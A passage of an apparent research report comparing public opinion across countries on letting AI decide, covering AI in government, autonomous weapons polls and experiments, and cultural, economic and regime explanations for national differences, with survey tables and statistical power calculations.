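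Researchers at IE University have tended to explain support for AI in government by disappointment with politicians. In 2019 they wrote that this support "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on their 2021 survey, pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy" in an interview that NBC Washington published that year. Neither the 2019 survey nor the 2021 survey tested this explanation.

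Pickering and colleagues found no sign that people who trust their government least are the keenest to let AI take over, as would be expected if anger were the main cause. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI decide. Support was about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale among people with the highest trust score than among those with the lowest. In the United Kingdom, trust in government had no significant relationship with support for replacing politicians with AI, but people with more trust were more supportive of AI that assists politicians. Pickering and colleagues also cite a German study by König (2023), in which people with populist views were more sceptical of AI in politics than others.

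A habit of choosing high numbers is unlikely to explain the Japanese result. People with that habit would report both more fear of AI and more support for it, but those who were more afraid of AI supported it less.

Confidence in AI is a better predictor, but its effect is limited. In both countries, people who saw many beneficial uses for AI were more supportive of both roles, and the effect was more than twice as strong for assistance as for replacement. In the British model, an otherwise average person who gave AI's benefits the highest rating would score only about 1.6 out of 5 on letting AI decide. Thinking that AI is good at something evidently isn't enough to make most people want to be under its authority. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) found the same reluctance at work, where 90% of people in ten European countries preferred a human boss who sometimes makes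 mistakes to a flawless AI boss.

Comparisons between countries give a little more support to the anger explanation. Pew Research Center finds that Swedes have a relatively high opinion of their elected officials and that the Dutch are less critical than most. In both countries, more people opposed than favoured giving seats to an algorithm in 2021. The British are an exception. Their average trust in government was 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, below Japan's 3.36, yet they were much more opposed than the Japanese to letting AI decide.

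Anger may still raise support for AI on some questions without making anyone want an AI government. Support is highest on questions that compare AI with politicians or ask about removing some of them, and dissatisfied voters can use their answers to complain. Support is much lower when the alternative is a civil servant or the respondent's own judgement. The 51% and the 37% are therefore weak evidence that people would accept AI with political authority. A government that replaced officials with AI because of these figures would probably find that many of the people who had agreed wanted better politicians, and would object to the algorithm as soon as it ruled against them.

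## Whether people would let machines use military force

Citizens of a democracy can vote against a government whose use of AI they oppose, but the people an army attacks usually have no vote in the country that sent it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, which puts it at the far end of the Swiss scale. In polls about such weapons in general, opponents outnumber supporters almost everywhere. But many people who reject the general idea find a particular weapon acceptable, and Americans become more willing to accept such weapons when they hear that other countries are building them or that they would protect American soldiers.

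### Polls for the campaign against autonomous weapons

Much of the multinational polling uses one question, which Ipsos asked on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) covers an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention. They then said how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

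On average, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. Opposition was highest in Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) and Hungary (70%). India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that most people were opposed even in five countries that were especially active in developing such weapons: Russia (58%), the United Kingdom (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%). The sponsor's question mentioned legal and moral implications, which may have raised opposition a little. But everyone read the same statement, so the wording is unlikely to explain why Swedes and Indians answered so differently.

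Average opinion on autonomous weapons hardly changed between January 2017 and late 2018. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reported 61% opposed and 22% in favour in late 2018, compared with 56% and 24% in January 2017. Opinion in individual countries changed much more. Support in China fell from 47% in 2017, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, to 32% in 2018. Support in India went from 60% to 50% and then to 56%. Israelis were evenly split in 2018, at 41% each way, but a majority opposed the weapons in the next round. The 15-point fall in China is too large to be chance, and the question's wording was identical. Either opinion there changed quickly or the panel's membership did, so either way one round gives only a rough idea of where a country stands.

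India's majority came from an online sample of 500 people who were more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole. Ipsos later polled 30 countries for *Attack of the Drones* (2023) and interviewed about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, though still only in towns and cities. Worry about AI-enabled autonomous weapons was lowest in India (54%) and highest in Indonesia (81%), with an average of 69%. India's unusual position therefore doesn't seem to result entirely from the use of online panels.

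However, the same poll suggests that this ranking has little to do with weapons. Indians were also the least worried about deepfakes, hacking and surveillance (55% or 56% for each), and Indonesians the most worried (83% to 89%). The weapons question seems mainly to have measured how readily people in each country say they are worried about anything involving AI.

Strong opposition to autonomous weapons can also exist alongside relatively low fear of them. Sweden had the highest opposition in the 28-country poll, but in 2023 Swedes were the least likely to see a real threat of an AI defence system breaking free of human control (45%, against an average of 60%). Moral objections may matter more to them. Across all 28 countries, 66% of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42% worried about technical failures (respondents could give more than one reason).

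These polls predate most of the fighting in which AI has played a visible part. Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons again in 27 countries in September and October 2024, for Lex International. The announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method and sample but gives no results.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

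*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides more recent figures. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. By then, autonomous drones had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives average ratings in four of the countries. Only the last three uses involve killing. Within each set of three, the human operator has less control with each row.

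| Military use of AI | United Kingdom | Germany | France | Italy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 | 0.31 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 | 0.16 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 | 0.43 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 | 0.37 |
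| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 0.48 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 0.76 |

The last use had the lowest average in all nine countries. These four publics also disagree most about it, just as the British and the Japanese disagreed more about AI replacing politicians than about AI assisting them.

Even so, the United Kingdom was the only one of the nine countries where the autonomous weapon's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with the 61% who opposed such weapons five years earlier. Opposition may have softened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the questions also differ. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds protective and doesn't mention civilians, while Ipsos had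 asked about use in war generally. The 2026 averages also exclude people who said they could not judge. About a quarter of respondents in the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy gave the autonomous weapon no rating, as did about a third in France. France also had the largest share of undecided people in the 28-country poll (30%).

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was almost identical in the four countries, between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7. Yet Italians gave 4.65 to a weapon that violates this principle. Some may have pictured a system that shoots down missiles, or agreed with the principle without thinking about what it would rule out. A diplomat who relied on the answers about the principle would expect the four publics to support the same treaty, but they might disagree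 over which weapons it should cover.

Americans also support human control more widely as a general principle than when asked about AI weapons. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in March, found that 75% of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", while 11% disagreed. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. The permissive share was larger even though the second question excluded human control more explicitly.

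### How firm the opposition is

An ordinary poll question about autonomous weapons mentions no particular enemy, alternative weapon or record of mistakes, though voters would hear about these in a real debate. Researchers have used survey experiments to test how much such information matters.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that most, including most of the military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. According to Good Authority, supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Active-duty personnel did not share that reasoning.

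Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked Americans a version of an earlier survey question and told some of them that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. People were much more willing to use the weapons when told they would protect troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on the circumstances, so campaigners should be careful about claiming that such weapons offend the public conscience.

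Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that these conditions favoured the weapons because they asked people to assume benefits. In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz denied any bias and argued that the plain question mixes views of autonomy with views of weapons, since someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. Both have a point. Horowitz's experiment shows how people respond if they believe the weapons protect soldiers. It doesn't show how many would believe this after hearing the other side, or whether a warning about civilian deaths would shift their views just as far the other way.

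Competition has a similar effect. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% would support developing them if other countries did so first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a sample of 3,128 adults and a 13-point rise in strong support, to 25%. That is nearly as large as the 14-point rise in total support, so the prospect of rivals developing these weapons first seems to produce firm supporters and not just reluctant ones.

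*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,500 Americans. Hearing that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for them, and so did hearing that allies were. The result for allies suggests that something besides fear of an enemy is involved. People may also find a weapon more normal once friendly countries are developing it. Hearing about this competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so news of an arms race could, at least in the United States, increase support for the weapons without reducing support for a treaty.

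In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections to autonomous weapons on Americans: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that no one would clearly be responsible for the harm they cause, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended mainly on the risk of error, and the other two arguments had little effect.

This seems to conflict with the Ipsos finding that two-thirds of opponents object to machines killing at all. People may give pollsters a moral reason because it comes to mind easily, when their real worry is that the weapon will hit the wrong target. But the moral objection could also be sincere and common without having any effect in the experiment, because an experiment of this kind measures only what changes people's minds. Someone who already thinks that killing by machine is undignified will not become more opposed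 on reading that it is, whereas a specific risk of error may be new to them.

Most of these experiments involved only Americans, whose behaviour in the Trust game was a poor guide to how Japanese players would treat AI agents. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports experiments in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of attacking the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists as the target, which critics suspected of inflating support. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the other three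 groups. The similar effect of risk information, despite this difference in support, is useful to a negotiator who wants to know whether an argument about reliability would work abroad.

### Nuclear launch and the countries no one has asked

There is much less evidence on nuclear weapons. None of these multinational polls included a question about whether AI should help decide whether to launch them. The closest is the 2023 question about a defence system that breaks free of human control, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

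Researchers have run experiments on automated nuclear launch with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. They described a future Russian invasion of Estonia and tested whether a nuclear threat is more credible when leaders have given up some human control over carrying it out. It might be more credible because an enemy may expect a human leader to back down at the last moment, but cannot expect that of an automatic system. The results supported this in limited circumstances. However, the experiments tested whether a threat would work, and a voter could think that an automated threat would deter Russia and still oppose her own government building the system.

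Surveys often leave out the countries where the question is most urgent. Neither the 28-country Ipsos poll nor the 2026 survey covered Ukraine. The 2026 survey also left out Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and the four-country experiment included none of them. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) did cover India and Japan, along with France and the United States, but it examined which stories about such weapons resonate with the public, not what would change people's support.

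Evidence on military officers' views is also limited. Carpenter's result for American personnel is more than a decade old, and no multinational survey shows whether officers in other countries agree. Officers advise governments on which limits an army could accept, so their views may matter more in a negotiation than the public's.

### From AI doctors to autonomous weapons

Countries seem to differ about as much over military AI as over civilian AI. In the 2026 survey, differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in support for the six military uses. The share was about 8% for willingness to delegate civilian roles, and 5% to 7% in the study by Bautista and colleagues. The military figure might have been higher if the survey had included India or Turkey.

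Opposition to autonomous weapons in 2020–21 ranged from 76% in Sweden to at most 44% in India, a gap of at least 32 points. Willingness to accept an AI doctor differed by 46 points between the most and least willing countries. Several countries had majority support for an AI doctor, but only India had a majority in favour of autonomous weapons. Most publics opposed the weapons, by majorities of different sizes.

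People who like AI in general are more willing to see armies use it. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI would help the economy, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and humanity's response to existential threats. People who scored one point higher on belief in these benefits rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average, after adjustment for age, education, hawkishness and other views. Belief in these benefits was the strongest predictor in the survey, and even for the fully autonomous weapon it was about four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition to machines that kill.

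The link is less direct than it looks, because none of the four questions was about letting AI decide anything on the respondent's behalf. Researchers have not asked the same people about both AI doctors and autonomous weapons in any multinational survey, so how closely views on the two are related is unknown.

Some respondents' habit of choosing high numbers may also have inflated the correlation between seeing benefits in AI and supporting its military uses. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some respondents want the technology because they think it is dangerous and expect their enemies to have it, but a habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same result.

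A better reason to expect some connection comes from *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Bigman and Gray found this aversion in medicine, law, driving and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Someone with that objection should reject both the AI doctor and the autonomous weapon. But a patient can weigh an AI doctor's lack of feeling against a shorter wait for her own diagnosis, whereas the people who benefit from a weapon are usually not the ones harmed by its mistakes.

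National averages show only a limited connection between willingness to delegate civilian roles to AI and support for autonomous weapons. India is near the top for delegation and was the only country in favour of the weapons, while Sweden is near the bottom and had the strongest opposition. But South Korea is in the middle on delegation, and 74% of South Koreans opposed the weapons in 2018, more than in almost any other country. The United Kingdom and China are at opposite ends on delegation, yet the shares opposed to autonomous weapons in 2020–21 differed by only three percentage points.

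The 2026 survey allows a closer comparison, because the same people also rated six police uses of AI, such as live facial recognition and crime prediction. China, Taiwan and Spain were the three most supportive countries for both police and military uses (Jungherr 2026, *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*). Across all nine countries, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the other six countries, the correlation is only about 0.2, so a country's rank on police AI barely predicts its rank on military AI.

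The United States is the clearest case, ranking last of the nine countries in support for police AI but in the middle for military AI. Americans may trust their military more than their police, or they may be warier of police AI because it would monitor them, while military AI would target other people.

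## Whether culture, economic need or political regime explains the differences

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several reasons why people in some countries are more willing than people in others to let AI decide, including trust in institutions, shortages of doctors and teachers, official stories of national progress, and strict social norms. They tested none of these, because their model included information about individuals but not about the countries they live in. Most of the suggested reasons fall under culture, economic need or political regime.

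Culture, economic need and political regime are hard to separate as explanations because they often vary together. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, all near the top for willingness, are on the whole poorer, stricter about social norms and less democratic than France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which are near the bottom. Exceptions such as democratic India and wealthy Saudi Arabia are therefore more useful than the general pattern for telling the explanations apart.

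### Whether people want to control AI

Some psychologists explain national differences by how people see themselves. People with an independent view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them to get what they want, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as part of their surroundings and expect to be shaped by them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that people apply the same views to AI. If so, people with an independent view would want to control AI and keep it in the background, while those with an interdependent view would care more about feeling connected to it and be less troubled if it acted on its own initiative.

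Ge and colleagues first checked that the groups they planned to compare see themselves differently. Respondents chose among seven pictures of how much a person and the environment should ideally influence each other, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.5 for European Americans, 4.2 for African Americans and 3.6 for Chinese respondents.

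In the main survey, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese respondents each read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that protects wildlife. They rated how important control and connection were, then chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

| Question | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of having control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
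| Importance of a sense of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has autonomy to AI that has little | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that interacts with people on its own terms, not theirs | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The difference over control is the smallest of these. Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in the importance of control, compared with 17% for connection. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale, so nothing in the survey suggests they would object to a rule letting a person stop an AI system. But three-quarters of them preferred AI with autonomy, which is closer to delegation, compared with only about a quarter of European Americans.

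African Americans cared more about connection than European Americans did, and more of them preferred AI with autonomy. Both groups live under the same government and in the same national economy, so a difference in regime can't explain these gaps. The gaps also remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for income, age, gender and familiarity with AI, which counts against income as the explanation.

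The main weakness is that Ge and colleagues measured views of the self in one survey and preferences about AI in another. Their data therefore can't show whether Chinese people with a more interdependent view of themselves want less control over AI than other Chinese people, as the theory implies. The samples were also small, and the Chinese respondents were on average nearly nine years younger than the European Americans and more likely to be men (70% compared with 46%).

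Ge and colleagues expect interdependent views throughout East Asia, but the results from Japan and South Korea are hard to reconcile with this. Japan ranked low on trust in AI, and South Korea ranked only in the middle on delegation.

South Korea is also a problem for the argument about strict norms. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people who are used to following formal rules may see decisions by a rule-following system as legitimate. But when the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues measured the strictness of norms in 33 countries, South Korea scored higher than China, where people are more willing to delegate decisions to AI. Their study did not cover Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

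Cultures may also differ in what people want AI to protect. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to choose 11 times between two AI systems for medicine, bank loans or education. Each system came with four principles drawn at random from a list of 11, so the choices show how much each principle matters to people. Solidarity mattered least overall. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, Carroll and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Australians and 56% of Germans would choose the one with privacy, but only about 52% of Chinese respondents would.

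Chinese respondents also gave little weight to avoiding harm. They were the most likely to belong to a group that Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged", which made up 47% of the whole sample. Its members had almost no preference among the principles, though they slightly favored developers who accept legal responsibility.

Careless answers could also produce weak preferences, but they would weaken all of them about equally. The Chinese respondents' weights for fairness and transparency were around 80% of the whole sample's, while their weights for privacy and avoiding harm were only around 30%. So they probably did care less about privacy in particular, although estimates from 205 people are rough. They may have valued fairness partly because its description included being able to appeal against an AI decision.

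None of this shows that an old cultural tradition is the cause. The political regime could explain the values instead, since people who have lived for years with extensive state surveillance may have stopped expecting privacy.

### What a comparison of 20 countries can rule out

Dong and colleagues compared 11 national indices with fear of AI in each of six occupations, and none of the 66 correlations was significant. The indices included gross domestic product, the rule of law, religiosity, looseness of social norms, and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of individualism.

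This seems to count against all three explanations at once, because the indices cover wealth, government and culture. But 20 countries are too few to detect anything except a strong relationship. To test a correlation r, a statistician calculates:

t = r × √(20 − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With 20 countries, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least about 0.44 in either direction (t above 2.10 or below −2.10). An index could therefore account for nearly a fifth of the variation between countries (0.44² ≈ 0.19) and still fall short of significance.

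If the true correlation between individualism and fear were 0.3, a study of 20 countries would find a significant result only about one time in four. A study would need about 85 countries to find one four times in five. If an index had a true correlation of 0.7 with fear, which would account for about half of the variation, a 20-country study would find a significant result about 95% of the time. The null result is therefore good evidence that no single index on the list explains most of the differences in fear, but only weak evidence against smaller correlations.

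It also concerns fear rather than willingness to let AI decide, and an index could be related to one but not the other. A national habit of choosing high numbers would add more noise, making real correlations harder to find.

### Scarce doctors and expected growth

One economic explanation is that acceptance of AI depends on what people compare it with. Someone in Paris may compare an AI doctor with her own doctor, while someone in a village without a clinic compares it with no doctor at all. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe acceptance in such places as pragmatic, since people may value AI for filling gaps and still prefer a trusted professional. A related idea is that people who have seen their country's economy grow quickly expect new technology to bring more growth, and so worry less about its risks.

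Several surveys fit the explanation that economic need makes people more willing to let AI decide. People in poorer countries were generally more willing to trust AI in the Melbourne survey, less concerned about it in Pew's, and more willing to let it make the final decision on a diagnosis in the hospital survey. No other national characteristic has correlated with attitudes to AI in so many surveys. But income is also correlated with many other things, including schooling, press freedom and the age of the population, so these results don't show that need is the reason.

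If need were the main reason, countries should differ most over AI doctors and teachers, because the supply of human ones varies so much. They don't. Yankouskaya and colleagues report how far countries typically were from the average for each role:

| AI role | Average willingness | Standard deviation between countries | The same on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 12.7 points | 0.69 |
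| Mental-health adviser | 60.6% | 16.2 points | 0.68 |
| Teacher | 49.8% | 13.9 points | 0.56 |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 12.0 points | 0.48 |

The last column is an approximate conversion of the two before it and adjusts for percentages having less room to vary when most people agree. On either measure, countries differed least over the AI doctor. Some of the variation over the companion may arise because people understand the word differently. Stigma may explain some of the variation over the mental-health adviser, because a chatbot offers privacy where people are ashamed to seek help. The comparison suggests that a shortage of doctors is not the main cause of the differences, but it isn't conclusive, because fear of a wrong diagnosis could limit acceptance of an AI doctor everywhere.

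Comparisons within countries also cast doubt on economic need as the explanation. If people accept AI because they lack services, poorer and less educated people should be the keenest. Yet less educated people were the more concerned group in many of the countries Pew surveyed, and in Switzerland they turned against AI diagnosis while graduates did not.

This objection is weaker against expected growth, because rich and poor people in a growing country may both expect AI to help the country. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people who were optimistic about their own future were more willing to delegate, by 5 to 11 percentage points depending on the role. But most of the variance between countries remained after they adjusted for that optimism and the other personal traits. The survey also did not measure confidence in the country's economy, which is different from confidence in one's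 own future.

Some countries don't fit the income pattern. For example, people in rich Singapore and Switzerland are fairly trusting of AI, while Brazilians are among the most concerned in Pew's results. The United Arab Emirates counts as an emerging economy, but its income per person is similar to Western Europe's, so a lack of clinics is unlikely to explain its public's positive view of AI.

### Facial recognition under four governments

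People may also accept AI because they trust the state that promotes it, or because they are not free to object. Facial recognition is a good test, since governments use it on people who have not asked for it. It involves less delegation than an AI doctor, because a person may still decide what to do after the software matches a face.

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed internet users in China, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany in August and September 2019 for *Between security and convenience* (2021). The table covers the 6,099 respondents who had heard of facial recognition.

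| Response | China | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept private use | 71% | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Accept the central government running it | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies running it | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

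Private use here means people's own use, such as unlocking a phone. When asked who should run the technology, respondents could accept more than one answer.

The last two rows are the best evidence for the regime explanation. Chinese respondents were 43 points more likely to accept their central government as the operator than private companies, while Americans were only 5 points more likely. Chinese respondents also accepted companies less often than Americans did, which a general cultural openness to AI would not explain, so their acceptance seems to depend on who operates the AI.

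The rows on private and government use, however, suggest that trust in the state is not the main reason for China's high general acceptance. China's acceptance of private use was 26 points above the average of the other three countries, but its acceptance of government use was only 12 points above. If trust in the state were the main reason, the lead should have been larger for government use.

East and west Germany provide one of two comparisons that come close to holding culture constant while the regime differs. East Germans lived under a dictatorship with an extensive secret police until 1989. In the survey, 40% of respondents in the east accepted facial recognition, compared with 37% in the west. Only 172 respondents were from the east, so a difference of up to about 8 points could be due to chance. The survey therefore provides no evidence of a lasting effect of the old regime, but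 it can't rule out a moderate one.

China and Taiwan are a similar pair, with a shared written language and much shared cultural history, but China is a one-party state and Taiwan is a democracy. Jungherr found that both were among the three publics, out of nine, most supportive of police and military uses of AI, which suggests that one-party rule isn't necessary for high acceptance. However, the third was Spain, which doesn't share their culture. Regime also doesn't easily explain India, a democracy that ranks near the top in willingness to delegate decisions to AI.

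Yankouskaya and colleagues cite research in which people accept automated decisions more readily when institutions are transparent and accountable. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that citizens trust state-led technology more in parts of Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Sweden has some of the world's most transparent institutions but ranks near the bottom for willingness to let AI decide, while Egypt and Saudi Arabia rank near the top. Accountability may raise acceptance within a country, as British experiments on public services suggest, but it does not explain why these countries rank as they do.

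### Ordinary cameras and AI cameras

A more recent experiment separates attitudes to AI from attitudes to surveillance. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) described three kinds of traffic surveillance to 601 people from China, Europe and the United States. Each person rated their acceptance of all three on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for age and gender.

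| Kind of traffic surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators watch the footage | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analyses the footage and officers act on the results | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI also identifies offenders and public screens show their faces and names | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

China, Europe and the United States hardly differed on ordinary cameras. On AI cameras, China differed from Europe by 1.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and from the United States by 1.30. With public shaming added, the gaps were 1.76 and 1.58, respectively. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

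Those effect sizes probably overstate the gaps. In the first row of differences, China's lead over Europe on AI cameras is 1.04 both as an effect size and in points on the scale, so the standard deviation used must have been about one point, which is low for ratings of this kind. Wang and colleagues seem to have divided by the variation left after their model removed stable differences between people. Dividing by all the variation, the more usual method, would give smaller effects. Even so, a difference of one to nearly two points on a seven-point scale is substantial.

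Adding AI to the cameras lowered acceptance by about a point in Europe and the United States, even though the AI only advised officers, and made almost no difference in China. The gap between countries therefore came more from Western resistance to AI than from Chinese enthusiasm for it.

The result for ordinary cameras counts against the broadest versions of the cultural and regime explanations. If Chinese people put collective safety above privacy, or generally deferred to the authorities, they should have been more accepting of ordinary cameras too. A habit of choosing high numbers would also have raised their scores for those cameras, and it is an even less likely explanation because two of the four acceptance items were negatively worded.

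Wang and colleagues recruited some respondents through acquaintances, did not ask about education, and offered the questionnaire only in English and Chinese, so many Europeans must have answered in a second language. These weaknesses could distort the size of the gaps, but they are less likely to explain why the same people agreed about ordinary cameras and disagreed about AI ones.

### Approval, habit or caution

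A high acceptance figure in China could mean that people approve of the technology, are used to it, or are careful about what they tell a pollster. Kostka and colleagues say they cannot rule out preference falsification, even though respondents knew their data would be anonymous.

Caution about voicing objections should raise acceptance most on the questions where objecting seems riskiest. Objecting to government use of facial recognition is surely riskier than objecting to its use on phones, yet Chinese respondents were 20 points less likely to accept government use. They were also no more supportive than Westerners of ordinary traffic cameras, which the authorities run too. People who simply wanted to sound loyal would probably have answered differently. Respondents may still have been cautious about criticizing AI specifically, since the Chinese government promotes it as a national priority.

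Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that people accept what they are used to, though they did not test it. Ordinary cameras have been common for decades in all three regions, and acceptance of them is about equal. AI is more common in daily life in China, from payments to policing, and people there may have stopped noticing it. In the 2019 survey, more than 78% of Chinese respondents had come across facial recognition on smartphones, compared with 59% of Americans.

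The survey by Kostka and colleagues only partly supports this. People who often used facial recognition privately were more accepting of it in China and the United States, but they may have used it because they already liked it. People who were often exposed to it in public places, which they don't choose, were not more accepting in any of the four countries, and in Germany they were less accepting. Using AI doesn't always reassure people about AI in general either, since most Americans who use it daily are still worried.

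Other evidence suggests real but conditional approval. In China, 68% of respondents thought facial recognition brought more benefits than risks, compared with 51% to 54% in the other countries. People in all four countries were more accepting if they thought it improved security or efficiency, and less accepting if they expected it to violate privacy. Chinese respondents who expected it to increase surveillance were also less accepting. Many Chinese respondents therefore seem to approve of the convenience and safety but not of being watched.

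People can accept a technology and still want a way to avoid it. Kostka and colleagues cite a Chinese survey of 6,100 people in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% would have preferred the option of a traditional identity check. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) examined attitudes to facial recognition, contact tracing apps and the social credit system in the same four countries, and found a small but significant group of doubters whom earlier studies had overlooked. A Chinese negotiator who cited the 67% as a mandate for removing human alternatives would be going well beyond what people had said.

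### Which differences would last

If culture is the main cause, the gaps between countries could last for decades, because people learn their views of the self and of authority early in life. If economic need is the main cause, willingness to accept an AI diagnosis should fall towards the level in richer countries as poorer countries train more doctors. Differences caused by the political regime would last as long as the regime and its policy on AI, and could then change quickly. If habit matters most, Western acceptance of AI cameras should rise towards the Chinese level as the cameras spread.

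Culture, economic need and political regime don't explain some of the largest recorded changes well. American concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, while American culture, income and government changed very little. French- and German-speaking Swiss were almost equally accepting of AI diagnosis at first but differed clearly 17 months later. Lasting cultural values should have produced a gap from the start. News coverage and experience with chatbots seem to change opinion faster than culture, economic need or regime could, so even a difference with deep causes might not be stable enough to plan a treaty around.

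On present evidence, no explanation is strong enough to account for most of the differences. Richer publics do tend to be warier, but a shortage of services is a poor explanation for it. Culture has some support from the contrast between groups of Americans, and the regime has some from Chinese views on who should operate facial recognition. Habit fits the camera experiment best but is untested. Different data could separate them:

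| Possible main cause | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Surveys of migrants and their children | They keep attitudes typical of the country the family left |
| Economic need | Repeated surveys in districts before and after a clinic opens | Willingness to use an AI doctor falls once a human one is available |
| Regime | Experiments that vary who runs a system, with list experiments to detect hidden objections | Countries differ mainly over systems that the state runs |
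| Habit | Surveys in cities that install AI cameras at different times | Acceptance rises first in the cities that install them first |

Migrants are not typical of the country they leave, so researchers would have to compare people from the same country who moved at different ages or to different places. The clinic study has a similar problem if governments build clinics where people complain most.

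For comparisons between countries, Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend adding national measures of income, democracy, digital infrastructure, trust in institutions and AI policy. Their own 35 countries are probably too few to separate the effects of these measures, which are correlated. If the correlation between income and democracy were 0.7, for example, the variance of each estimated effect would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7²), or about twice what it would be if they were unrelated, so 35 countries would provide about as much information on either effect as 18 would with unrelated measures. Gallup's survey of more than 140 countries could separate the effects much better, but it would need a question about letting AI decide.

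## What states have agreed about human control of AI

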